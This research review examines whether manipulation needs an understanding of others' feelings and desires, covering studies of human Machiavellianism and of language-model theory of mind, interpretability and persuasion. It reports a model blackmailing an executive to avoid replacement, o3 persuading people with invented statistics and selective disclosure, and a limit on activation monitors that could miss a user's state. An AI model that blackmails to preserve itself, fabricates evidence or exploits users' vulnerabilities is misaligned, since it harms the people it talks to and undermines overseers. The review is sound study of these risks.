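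A low score might still reflect a lack of interest. *Challenging the “Empathic Deficits Hypothesis” of Machiavellianism*, which studied samples of 455 and 460 people, argues that Machiavellians have little compassion but can take another person's perspective well enough. This is compatible with the low test scores if the tests ask how best to handle someone's feelings, since a person who understands the feelings perfectly may still lose marks for a callous answer. Machiavellianism also combines a planful side, which goes with better predictions about other people, and an antagonistic side, which goes with worse ones, so a single correlation for the whole trait hides both relationships.

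In 2007, Elizabeth Austin and colleagues asked people more directly about emotional manipulation, using a questionnaire with items such as whether they can make someone feel guilty or anxious to get their way. Machiavellian people scored higher on it, but the scores were unrelated to emotional intelligence. Austin and colleagues noted that because Machiavellians have low emotional intelligence, it is unclear whether their manipulation works.

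*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation* later combined data on 5,687 people and found that those who rated their emotional abilities highly scored slightly higher on Austin's manipulation scale but lower on a scale about making others feel worse. The wording may explain some of the difference. Austin's questions are largely about know-how, and someone who claims to be good with emotions will probably also claim to be good at exploiting them. The other scale's questions are more about what people do.

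| Measure of manipulativeness | What it mainly captures | Measure of understanding or empathy | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Willingness | Tests about thoughts | −0.15 | Song and colleagues |
| Psychopathy | Willingness | Tests about feelings | −0.12 | Song and colleagues |
| Machiavellianism | Willingness | Self-rated understanding of others | −0.09 | Shukla and Upadhyay |
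| Machiavellianism | Willingness | Self-rated sharing of feelings | −0.29 | Shukla and Upadhyay |
| Machiavellianism | Willingness | Emotional intelligence tests | −0.31 | Miao and colleagues |
| Machiavellianism | Willingness | Self-described emotional intelligence | −0.27 | Miao and colleagues |
| Emotional manipulation | Self-rated skill | Self-rated emotional abilities | +0.10 | *A Meta-Analytic Investigation* |
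| Making others feel worse | Self-reported use | Self-described emotional intelligence | −0.16 | *A Meta-Analytic Investigation* |

None of these correlations involves success, which would require checking what happened to the target.

They also can't show whether emotional insight helps people who want to manipulate. Burglars may be no better than other people at picking locks, because many go in through open windows, but the skill would still help a burglar. To find out whether insight helps manipulators in the same way, researchers have to look at how willingness to manipulate combines with emotional insight.

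In 2011, Stéphane Côté and colleagues measured how much people knew about managing emotions, how Machiavellian they were, and how often they mistreated coworkers, for example by embarrassing them in public. Machiavellianism was more strongly linked to mistreatment among people who knew more about managing emotions. In a separate experiment, the same knowledge strengthened the link between caring about being moral and behaving generously. Nagler, Reiter and colleagues likewise found, in a study of 594 people titled *Is there a ‘‘dark intelligence’’?*, that the link between emotional skills and emotional manipulation depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic the person was.

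So emotional skill may help people do more of what they were already inclined to do. But embarrassing a colleague isn't necessarily manipulation, and neither study measured whether the victims did what the manipulator wanted.

### What manipulation requires in humans

People can be strongly disposed to manipulate without being unusually good at reading feelings, but this doesn't show that they could manipulate without understanding feelings at all. Even the adults who scored worst in these studies presumably know that guilt makes people give in, which a 14-month-old doesn't know. An ordinary understanding of feelings may be enough for sulking, flattery and guilt trips.

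Some influence on feelings may need even less understanding of others. Repacholi and Gopnik discuss toddlers who upset a sibling by taking away a comfort object. These toddlers may only have learned that taking the object makes the sibling cry, even if they seem to understand what the sibling wants. Whether that counts as manipulation is debatable, for the same reason as with an algorithm that keeps whichever notification works.

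There is less evidence about what makes manipulation effective. The persuasion tasks suggest that understanding beliefs helps children build relevant arguments, and Côté's results suggest that emotional knowledge makes adults who are inclined to harm others more harmful. A proper test would measure people's understanding of beliefs and feelings separately, give them all the same manipulative goal, and record what their targets did.

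Emotional insight is a poor warning sign of manipulativeness in humans. Given Miao and colleagues' correlation of −0.31, and again assuming bell curves, only about 40% of the more Machiavellian half of the population would score in the top half on emotional intelligence tests. Picking out the most perceptive people as likely manipulators would therefore be less accurate than chance. Indifference to other people's feelings is a somewhat better sign, but it is also common among people with no interest in manipulating anyone.

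## How well do language models infer what people feel and want?

Language models do well on written tests of what people feel and want, and score higher than the average person on several emotional-intelligence tests. These tests mostly measure knowledge of how people typically react. A manipulator needs to know how a particular person reacts, and there is much weaker evidence that models can infer this.

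### From a goal to a feeling

According to appraisal theory, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event in light of what they want. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) translates psychologist Ira Roseman's version of the theory into formal logic. The variables include whether the event fits the person's needs and goals, who is responsible for it, and how much the person can do about it.

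Suppose the widower's daughter cancels a Sunday visit. An observer can infer that he probably feels bad, because he wanted to see her and now can't. If he holds her responsible, he is likely to be angry. If snow has closed the road, he is more likely to be sad, and if he thinks she is staying away because he snapped at her last week, he may feel guilty. His feelings also depend on whether he can do anything about it, such as take a train to see her.

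How someone feels about a cancelled visit depends on whether he was looking forward to it or dreading it. To predict an emotion from an event, an observer therefore has to assume what the person wanted, even if the observer doesn't notice doing so. In one item from a standard test, an unpleasant supervisor has left Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must judge how Alfonso most likely feels. The correct answer is relief, which assumes that he wanted the supervisor gone.

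An observer has to attribute a desire to someone to predict their emotional reaction, but not always to recognise an emotion from direct signs. If the widower writes that he has been crying all afternoon, a model can recognise that he is sad and then infer what he wanted. Repacholi and Gopnik's toddlers similarly inferred from a disgusted face that the experimenter did not want the crackers.

### From behaviour to a desire

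People often don't state what they want, so an observer has to infer it from what they do. The usual method is to use Bayes' rule to combine how common each desire is with how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that desire.

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a long personal message at midnight, and the only two possibilities are that the user wants company or wants information. Before the message arrives, the chance that a user wants company is 0.3 and the chance that they want information is 0.7. People who want company send a message like this with probability 0.6, while people who want information do so with probability 0.1. The probability that this user wants company is then:

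(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Before the message, company was the less likely explanation. It is now much more likely than the alternative, because someone who wants company is six times as likely to send this message as someone who wants information. Later evidence can reverse this. Suppose the message ends with a precise question about pension forms, which someone who wants company would ask with probability 0.2 and someone who wants information with probability 0.7. Starting from a 0.72 probability that the person wants company, the same calculation gives 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.196), or about 0.42.

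The result also depends on who the user is. A nurse who works nights and writes at length to everyone might send such a message with probability 0.3 even when she only wants information. With that change, the first calculation gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.21), or about 0.46. An observer who used the figures for people in general would be fairly confident that she was lonely, and would probably be wrong. Brännström and Nieves make a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. They object that a version used to model theory of mind assumes everyone makes decisions in the same rational way.

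The example is simplified, since a person can want both company and information. There is also no reason to think that a language model does this arithmetic explicitly. The formula is useful mainly because it separates what a model can learn from its training text, such as how lonely people tend to write, from what it can learn only from the individual.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five emotional intelligence tests designed for people. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies, who were mostly students.

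| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Say what someone most likely feels, or what caused a feeling | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Name the two emotions in a longer scene | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | Expert judgment | 78% | 52% |
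| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Regulation) | Choose helpful thoughts about a setback of one's own | Research on coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Management) | Choose how to respond to an emotional colleague or client | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

The last test is probably the most relevant to influencing people, because test-takers must decide what to do about someone else's feelings. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The models did worse on this test than on any other, but they still scored 30 percentage points higher than the human participants.

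A model might score well because the questions were in its training data. The full item lists for the two situational tests are available online, so they could easily have been included. However, the models did better on the Geneva regulation test, whose items are under copyright, than on either situational test. Memorization is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

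Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new items modelled on the old ones. Raters found no close match among the originals for 88% of the new scenarios. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones, which is hard to explain if the model had merely memorized answers. The gap between versions was much larger on some individual tests. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of the emotion management test and 69% on the original, but 47% on its version of the blended emotions test and 68% on the original. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key for its own items, so a low score could mean that people misunderstood the emotions or that ChatGPT did.

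These tests have another limitation as evidence about manipulation. A model that gets Alfonso's item right agrees with appraisal theory about what someone in his position would usually feel. But a real person in that position might have been hoping for an apology before the supervisor left, and feel regret instead. The test marks "regret" wrong because Alfonso is fictional and no one can ask him what he feels.

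### Desires, emotions and beliefs on the same test

Models' scores on different tests are hard to compare because one test may be easier than another. But some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover several mental states in the same format.

In 2024, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues reported that models agreed with people's judgments about emotions in short scenarios at least as well as people agreed with each other. *ToMBench* (2024) combined eight kinds of theory of mind task from psychology. Its introduction raises the worry that models are like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

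*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) checked for one such cue by counting words that appear unusually often in correct or incorrect answers. It found that about 6% of the words in *ToMBench*'s answer options were associated with correctness in this way, compared with about 1% in the *ToMATO* benchmark.

Shinoda and colleagues built that benchmark by having two copies of Llama 3 70B play characters with different goals and personalities. Before each line of dialogue, the model wrote down what its character thought, wanted, felt, intended or knew, in notes the other character could not see. The researchers then removed these notes from the conversation and used them as the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions are about what a character wants or feels. Harder ones are about a misunderstanding, for example when Bob thinks Alice is relieved but she is frustrated.

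| Question | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a character wants | 81.9% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| What a character feels | 77.2% | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| What a character believes | 76.3% | 82.1% | 87.5% |
| A misunderstanding about a want | 71.8% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| A misunderstanding about a feeling | 72.0% | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| A misunderstanding about a belief | 60.2% | 62.8% | 84.4% |

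Both models did better on desires than on beliefs, and Shinoda and colleagues point out that children also understand desires first. But people found the questions about desires easier too. GPT-4o mini scored 11.9 points below people on desires and 11.2 points below them on beliefs, so it was no better at desires relative to people. Of the three states in the table, emotions had the largest gap, at 16.6 points, but the gap on questions about what a character knows was 23.6 points.

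The difference is clearer in questions about misunderstandings. GPT-4o mini matched people when one character had misread another's feelings, but scored 24 points lower than people when the mistake was about a belief. The human scores are rough because each comes from only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about three points, but a 24-point gap still amounts to about eight questions. This is some evidence that mistakes about another's beliefs were harder for these models to track than mistakes about another's feelings.

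The answer key consists of private thoughts written by the language models that played the characters, so a high score shows only that one model can recover what another wrote. Llama 3.1 also had an advantage because it is closely related to the model that wrote the conversations, and GPT-4o mini helped decide which questions were valid before it took the test.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. Overall accuracy rose from about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to over 80% for the best models of late 2025. Most results on emotions and desires were between 80% and 95%, while results on beliefs and knowledge varied much more from model to model. Models were worst at working out what another person can perceive, with a median accuracy of about 20%, even though human annotators agreed on every answer.

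A model can recognise feelings well while lacking abilities that seem more basic. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions, the last item on Wellman and Liu's scale for preschoolers, but only 62% on a task about whether someone knows something because they have seen it. Tong and colleagues suspect that models get much of their apparent theory of mind from patterns in language. That would explain the results, because people often write about their feelings but rarely describe what someone across a table can see.

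These scores should also be read with some caution because GPT-5.1 generated most of the questions it was later tested on. Human annotators checked all the questions, and the team revised or discarded those where an annotator's answer differed from GPT-5.1's. This probably removed many bad questions, but it may also have removed situations in which reasonable people would feel different things.

### Typical people and unusual people

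One of the tasks in *CogToM* is a written version of the broccoli and crackers experiment. Models averaged around 60% on it, compared with about 95% on a task about multiple desires. The average includes some old and weak models. One of these, Qwen-7B-Chat, got 5% of the broccoli questions right. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the model must have consistently favored wrong answers. It may have chosen the food that most people like and ignored the evidence about the person in the story, as the 14-month-olds seem to have done, but Tong and colleagues don't report which wrong answers it chose.

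If this explanation is right, the model had learned what people usually want but failed to replace that with what a particular person wanted. The same problem arises with the midnight nurse. A model that has learned how lonely people write will do well on average but misjudge anyone who writes that way for other reasons.

In *ToMATO*, models also generally did worse on characters who were neurotic, introverted or disagreeable. GPT-4o mini scored 75.5% on neurotic characters and 78.1% on stable ones, while the weaker Llama 3 8B scored 47.7% and 55.9%. These results suggest that anxious and withdrawn people are slightly harder for models to read, though they might be easier to manipulate in some ways. The gap is small for the better models, and it may partly reflect how well Llama 3 plays a neurotic person, since the characters are fictional and Llama 3 plays them.

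Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model would use what it infers when trying to persuade someone, which requires an interactive test.

### Traits and vulnerabilities in ordinary text

A manipulator can also use lasting facts about a person, many of which people reveal without meaning to. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age and income. In one of their examples, a writer complains of getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human labellers supplied the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with a careful reader rather than with official records.

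Models are much less accurate at inferring personality. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz reported in 2024 that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated Facebook users' personality traits from their posts, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 59% of the people the model placed in the more neurotic half would belong there, compared with 50% for guessing. An advertiser with a million customers can benefit from estimates this accurate, but they help little in deciding what to say to a particular customer.

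The widower's vulnerabilities are easier to identify than his personality because he has mentioned most of them. A model can easily infer that a man who writes about his late wife every evening is grieving. People also tend to mention debt and illness directly when they ask for advice about them. Some systems also use signals such as heart rate and pupil size, but ordinary messages already reveal a lot.

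Models sometimes recognise vulnerability without being asked to look for it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes test conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, a user asks for features to keep young, low-income players spending on a mobile game with elements of chance. The model identifies these players as vulnerable in its reasoning and refuses. In another, a user sends a jumble of technical terms, and the model considers whether the person is confused or unwell before deciding to reply patiently. These are selected examples from an automated audit, so they don't show how often the model recognises vulnerability or how often it is wrong.

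### Representations inside the model

Because a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, interpretability researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the same pattern of activations appears whenever someone in the text is afraid, whatever the wording, the model probably represents fear in some general form.

To find such patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who experiences the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to an emotion such as fear.

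They then checked that the vectors tracked the meaning of a situation and not just emotional words. A message about a dog that died that morning activated the "sad" vector even though it didn't contain the word "sad". In another test, they varied only the number of milligrams in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller for back pain, and the activations changed as the dose became dangerous.

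During a user's message, the emotion vectors mostly follow what the user seems to feel, but when the model is about to reply, they follow the emotional tone of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues showed this with eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood, such as one from a nervous user who needed a calm answer. Activations at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activations just before the reply. Activation of the "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases.

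In one exception, a user cheerfully reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller and feeling great, and the "terrified" vector became more active while the model was still processing the message. The user was not terrified, so the vector must have reflected the danger of the situation. Using these vectors to detect what a model thinks a user feels would therefore sometimes give false readings.

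The model also has separate vectors for the other speaker's emotion, so it can represent the user's feelings while writing its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the same vectors when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters, so the vectors are not specific to users. The model seems to use the same representations for a conversation with the widower as it would for one between two people in a novel.

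Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how each character feels, which would stay active even while the conversation was about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt. When characters in held-out test dialogues were hiding an emotion, the classifier identified it 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. They conclude that any such record is probably in a form that their method could not detect.

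A model may not have to maintain a continuous representation of a user's feelings, because it can look back at earlier text whenever that text becomes relevant. For example, the model in a companion app could go through a week of messages about gardening without representing a widower's loneliness, then retrieve his earlier remark about lonely evenings when he opens the cancellation page. A monitor that checked the model's activations during the gardening messages might find no sign of his loneliness.

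Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening emotion vectors. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. These experiments mainly concern what the researchers call the model's functional emotions, which are patterns of behaviour like those of a person with the emotion and need not involve any feeling. The experiments aren't evidence that a model manipulates people by representing their emotions.

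Other research has looked for representations of users' traits. In a 2024 paper on a dashboard for chatbots, Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of a Llama 2 chat model to detect how it represented a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they changed these representations, the model's answers changed. This is closer to what a manipulator would need, since it shows that a model can represent a user's traits and adjust its replies to fit them. But the study covered demographic traits, not wants or feelings.

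### Predicting how far someone will be moved

A model might understand a person's feelings without knowing what would change their mind. Shen and colleagues' experiment, in which people asked a chatbot for advice, also tested whether models could predict the chatbot's effects on them. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some conditions, and rated the statement again. Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, up or down.

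Shen and colleagues then gave four models the full conversation and the first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's predictions could therefore account for about a fifth (0.46² ≈ 0.21) of the variation in how much people's ratings changed.

The models were somewhat able to predict who would change their minds more than others, but they were bad at predicting by how much. GPT-4o's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, and Llama 3.1 70B's by nearly 17. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16 points, because that was the average change.

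They also had the participants' replies, which a manipulator would not yet have when choosing a message. People who are being persuaded often say so in their replies. Predicting the change from the whole conversation is therefore easier than choosing in advance a message that will cause it.

Giving the models a participant's profile made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453, Gemini's hardly changed, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. This is evidence against the idea that a few facts about a person let a model work out how to influence them. But the profiles contained demographic details and personality scores, not what the person wanted or how they felt that day. The study also measured influence as a change in belief, so a participant who kept the same opinion of AI but felt too guilty to close the chat would have counted as not influenced.

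The chatbot's aim did not significantly affect the size of the errors for three of the four models, but Llama's errors were larger when the aim was harmful. The correlations varied more. GPT-4o's was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and the participant's profile. All four models had their lowest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.34, when the chatbot had the profile and a benevolent aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that openly manipulative conversations have more predictable effects.

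Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception to the same conversations, and nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The exception was a simple rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, which had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the change.

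## Do models find out what a person wants before trying to persuade?

Language models mostly don't find out what a person wants before trying to persuade them. In experiments that let them ask, they tended to start arguing first, and they did badly against a target that only well-chosen facts could persuade. When researchers gave them the target's values and knowledge, the best models won most of their games. Yet one of those models persuaded roughly half of its human targets without that information, so a persuader can evidently often persuade people without finding out what they want.

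### Noticing patterns and planning

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, describe Harold, who buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can correctly predict that he will walk north, either by reasoning that he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is in the north lot, or by having noticed that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

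Now suppose Grace wants Harold to get his lunch. Noticing patterns can mislead her. If Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, his choice of door predicts where he will go. But urging him to use the south door won't help, because he will step outside and turn north. Grace has to change his belief, for example by getting him to look out of a south window. Ho and colleagues call this planning with theory of mind. It requires a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, not just knowledge of which things tend to occur together. People also influence each other by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without knowing why it works.

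Another of their examples depends on a desire. Grace wants Harold to find the truck but doesn't want to tip off their officemate Luke, so she says there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt. Grace had to know what each of them wanted in order to choose that lie.

### A game about what to say and what to leave out

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game, MindGames, to test for this kind of planning. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies. Under each policy, the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them may each rise, fall or stay the same. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target scores each proposal by adding a point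 for each known effect it likes and subtracting one for each it dislikes, then picks the proposal with the highest score.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose A over B and C, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The target knows that C raises speed, so C scores 1 while A and B score 0. It does not know four other facts: A raises speed, C lowers safety, B raises speed, and B raises trust. If the persuader discloses only the first two, A rises to 1, C falls to 0 and the target picks A. If the persuader discloses all four, B rises to 2 and the target picks B.

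The best tactic depends on what the target wants. The table gives the scores of A, B and C, in that order, and then the target's choice.

| What the target wants | Told nothing new | Told that A raises speed and C lowers safety | Told all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes all three | 0, 0, 1: C | 1, 0, 0: A | 1, 2, 0: B |
| Dislikes trust, likes the other two | 0, 0, 1: C | 1, 0, 0: A | 1, 0, 0: A |
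| Dislikes speed, likes the other two | 0, 0, −1: A or B | −1, 0, −2: B | −1, 0, −2: B |

A persuader facing the target in the second row can safely disclose everything. A persuader facing the target in the last row should say nothing about A and mention that B raises speed, which makes the scores 0, −1 and −1. Moore and colleagues designed their actual games to resemble the first row, so that disclosing everything always loses.

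They think a good persuader has to learn both what the target knows and what it values. But in this game, the values matter more. A persuader who knows them can state every fact that counts for A or against its rivals and leave out the rest. Repeating facts the target already knows does no harm. No other set of disclosures can put A further ahead, so this one wins any game that can be won. A persuader who knows exactly which facts the target lacks, but not what it values, has no such strategy, because targets who know the same things can need different disclosures, as the three in the table do.

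This is a strong case for putting desires before beliefs, at least in this game. But the case depends on a target that accepts every fact and draws no conclusion from hearing only good things about A. If the target were warier, its beliefs about the persuader would matter too.

Persuaders saw the target's values and knowledge in the revealed condition but had to ask or guess in the hidden condition. No condition revealed the values alone, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from knowing what the target wanted.

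### Against a perfectly rational target

The first target was a bot with fixed values. It answered honestly when asked what it knew or liked, volunteered nothing and ignored all rhetoric. Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people as persuaders. They won 29% of the 202 games in which the target's values were hidden and 22% of the 199 in which they were revealed, so seeing the values did not help them. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and many probably struggled with that.

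OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of the revealed games, where the persuader can see the target's values, but did 11 percentage points worse than people in the hidden ones. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of its revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which do less reasoning before they reply, won 20% or fewer even though they could see the target's values, which suggests that this information helps only a persuader that can work out what follows from it.

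*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In about 200 games per condition, o3 won 65% of the revealed games and 6% of the hidden ones.

Guessing would have done about as well as o3 did in the hidden games. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win, two are fatal and five are harmless. For a persuader who picks a fact at random six times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

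(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.221 × 0.340 ≈ 0.075

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then picking both needed facts. A random persuader does best with six picks, winning about 7.5% of the time.

In one game that o3 lost, it opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, and it pressed the same point in its next two messages. It didn't check how the bot felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, which might have swayed a person but could not change the bot's fixed values. In a hidden game that a human persuader won, the persuader used the second message to ask the bot what it liked and disliked. The bot disliked economic competitiveness, among other things, so the persuader pointed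 out that the bot's preferred proposal would increase competitiveness while the alternative would reduce it.

In a hidden game, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. Each extra fact could lose the game. The question averages combine questions about knowledge with questions about values, so they don't show whether o3 neglected values in particular.

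### Persuading people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In a role-play experiment with 152 participants, each target received values to follow and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In another experiment, with 79 participants, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Persuaders in the revealed condition saw some of the target's survey answers.

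| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed | Questions per game (hidden, revealed) | Facts disclosed per game (hidden, revealed) | Games kept (hidden, revealed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1, 3.4 | 2.5, 2.4 | 202, 199 |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7, 3.3 | 5.3, 4.0 | About 200 each |
| Role-playing people | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.9, 1.7 | 44, 62 |
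| Role-playing people | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4, 2.2 | 4.4, 3.7 | 43, 35 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6, 1.8 | 57, 48 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6, 1.1 | 5.1, 4.9 | 23, 18 |

Results changed most in the hidden games, where o3 had done no better than chance against the bot but won about half the time against role-playing people. It did so while asking fewer than one question every two games. Human persuaders also stopped asking many questions once they were talking to other people.

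The evidence that a model persuades people better when it knows what they want is much weaker than the jump from 43% to 94% suggests. Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before any conversation, did not match the target's values. That removed 182 of the 366 completed role-play games and 224 of the 370 completed games with people's own values. For o3 in the revealed condition with people's own values, it removed 65 of 83 games, so the 94% is 17 wins out of 18.

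When the researchers put the dropped games back, o3's scores in the hidden and revealed conditions no longer differed significantly (p = 0.13). The researchers also no longer found that revealing the target's values helped o3 more than it helped people, and that finding failed a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. In the role-play experiment, o3's rise from 51% to 66% was never significant. So the firm evidence that this information helps comes from the experiments with the bot, and the human experiments only suggest that it does.

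The evidence that o3 persuades people better than other people do is stronger. In the revealed condition, o3 beat human persuaders in both experiments. When targets had their own values, this lead just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), but with the dropped games included, o3 was significantly better in both the revealed and hidden conditions.

### How did o3 succeed without asking?

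According to Moore and colleagues, o3 persuaded people without planning around their mental states. They think it matched familiar arguments to the topic and supplied a lot of information, which people tolerated or even liked. They say o3 has an associative theory of mind, which works when the relevant facts are already available, and that people also have a causal one, which they use when they have to.

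The part about volume fits *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)*, which found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. But in MindGames, persuaders were not significantly more successful in games where they disclosed more distinct facts, and in the role-play experiment longer messages were associated with less success. The findings may still be compatible, because Moore and colleagues counted only the game's nine facts, and o3 said much more than that.

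Much of the extra material was invented, because the game specifies only whether a proposal will raise, lower or not affect something. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 described slow-turning turbines that shelter fish, a 2% royalty for town budgets and a 12% rise in coastal incomes. The target asked several interested questions about these details, and o3 won. This looks more like changing beliefs with made-up evidence than exploiting desires.

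General tactics help too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. People followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Human targets also volunteered what they wanted. In the ocean energy conversation, the target said the health of the oceans mattered most to them, and o3 immediately presented its proposal as the one for people who put oceans first. That was a revealed game, but people can volunteer the same information in a hidden game, which gives the persuader less need to ask. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 is good at choosing what to say once it knows a target's values but poor at drawing them out, so it gains more than human persuaders do from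 a talkative target.

The information people volunteered can't fully explain why o3 persuaded them. If o3 had used it to pick the right facts, those facts should have persuaded the bot too. Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded 51% of people in the hidden role-play games, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

### Did persuaders change what people wanted?

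A persuader who can't find facts that suit a target's values can try to change those values. Moore and colleagues think this happened when targets acted on their own. Across both conditions, o3 persuaded 66% of these targets but would have persuaded the bot in 12% of the same games. Human persuaders persuaded 45% and would have persuaded the bot in 4%. These gaps of 54 and 41 percentage points are larger than the gaps of 49 and 34 in the role-play experiment, where targets had a reason to stick to the values they were given. The researchers also cite a conversation in which o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which looks like an attempt to make the target care less about controls.

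This evidence is weak because the gaps grew by only 5 and 7 points, and estimating people's values from a short survey adds errors that could widen a gap by themselves. If a target cared about something the survey didn't cover, a choice that fit their values would look like a change in those values. Asking targets about their values again after the conversation would be a more direct test.

Part of the gap comes from how ties were broken rather than from values. When two proposals tied, the bot always kept its original favourite, whereas a person could switch to oblige the persuader without losing anything. In the role-play experiment, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good choice in 20%, and a better choice for themselves in the remaining 19%.

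A persuader can therefore win at MindGames without manipulating anyone. Some of these people ended up better off than the bot would have. But a persuader who hides B's advantages from someone who would prefer B has steered them towards a worse choice using only true statements. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models (2025)* also studies how models persuade by choosing which information to reveal, and finds that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gain substantially more from it.

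### Unable to ask, or not in the habit?

Moore and colleagues concede that o3 may have done poorly against the bot because of trouble with planning over several steps, with memory, or with keeping track of who knows what, rather than a weak grasp of other minds. The bot is also an odd conversational partner, which may put a model trained largely on cooperative conversation at a disadvantage. And the bot may sometimes have ignored a fact it had been told, because it relied on GPT-4o to recognise what each message disclosed. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought contained a disclosure.

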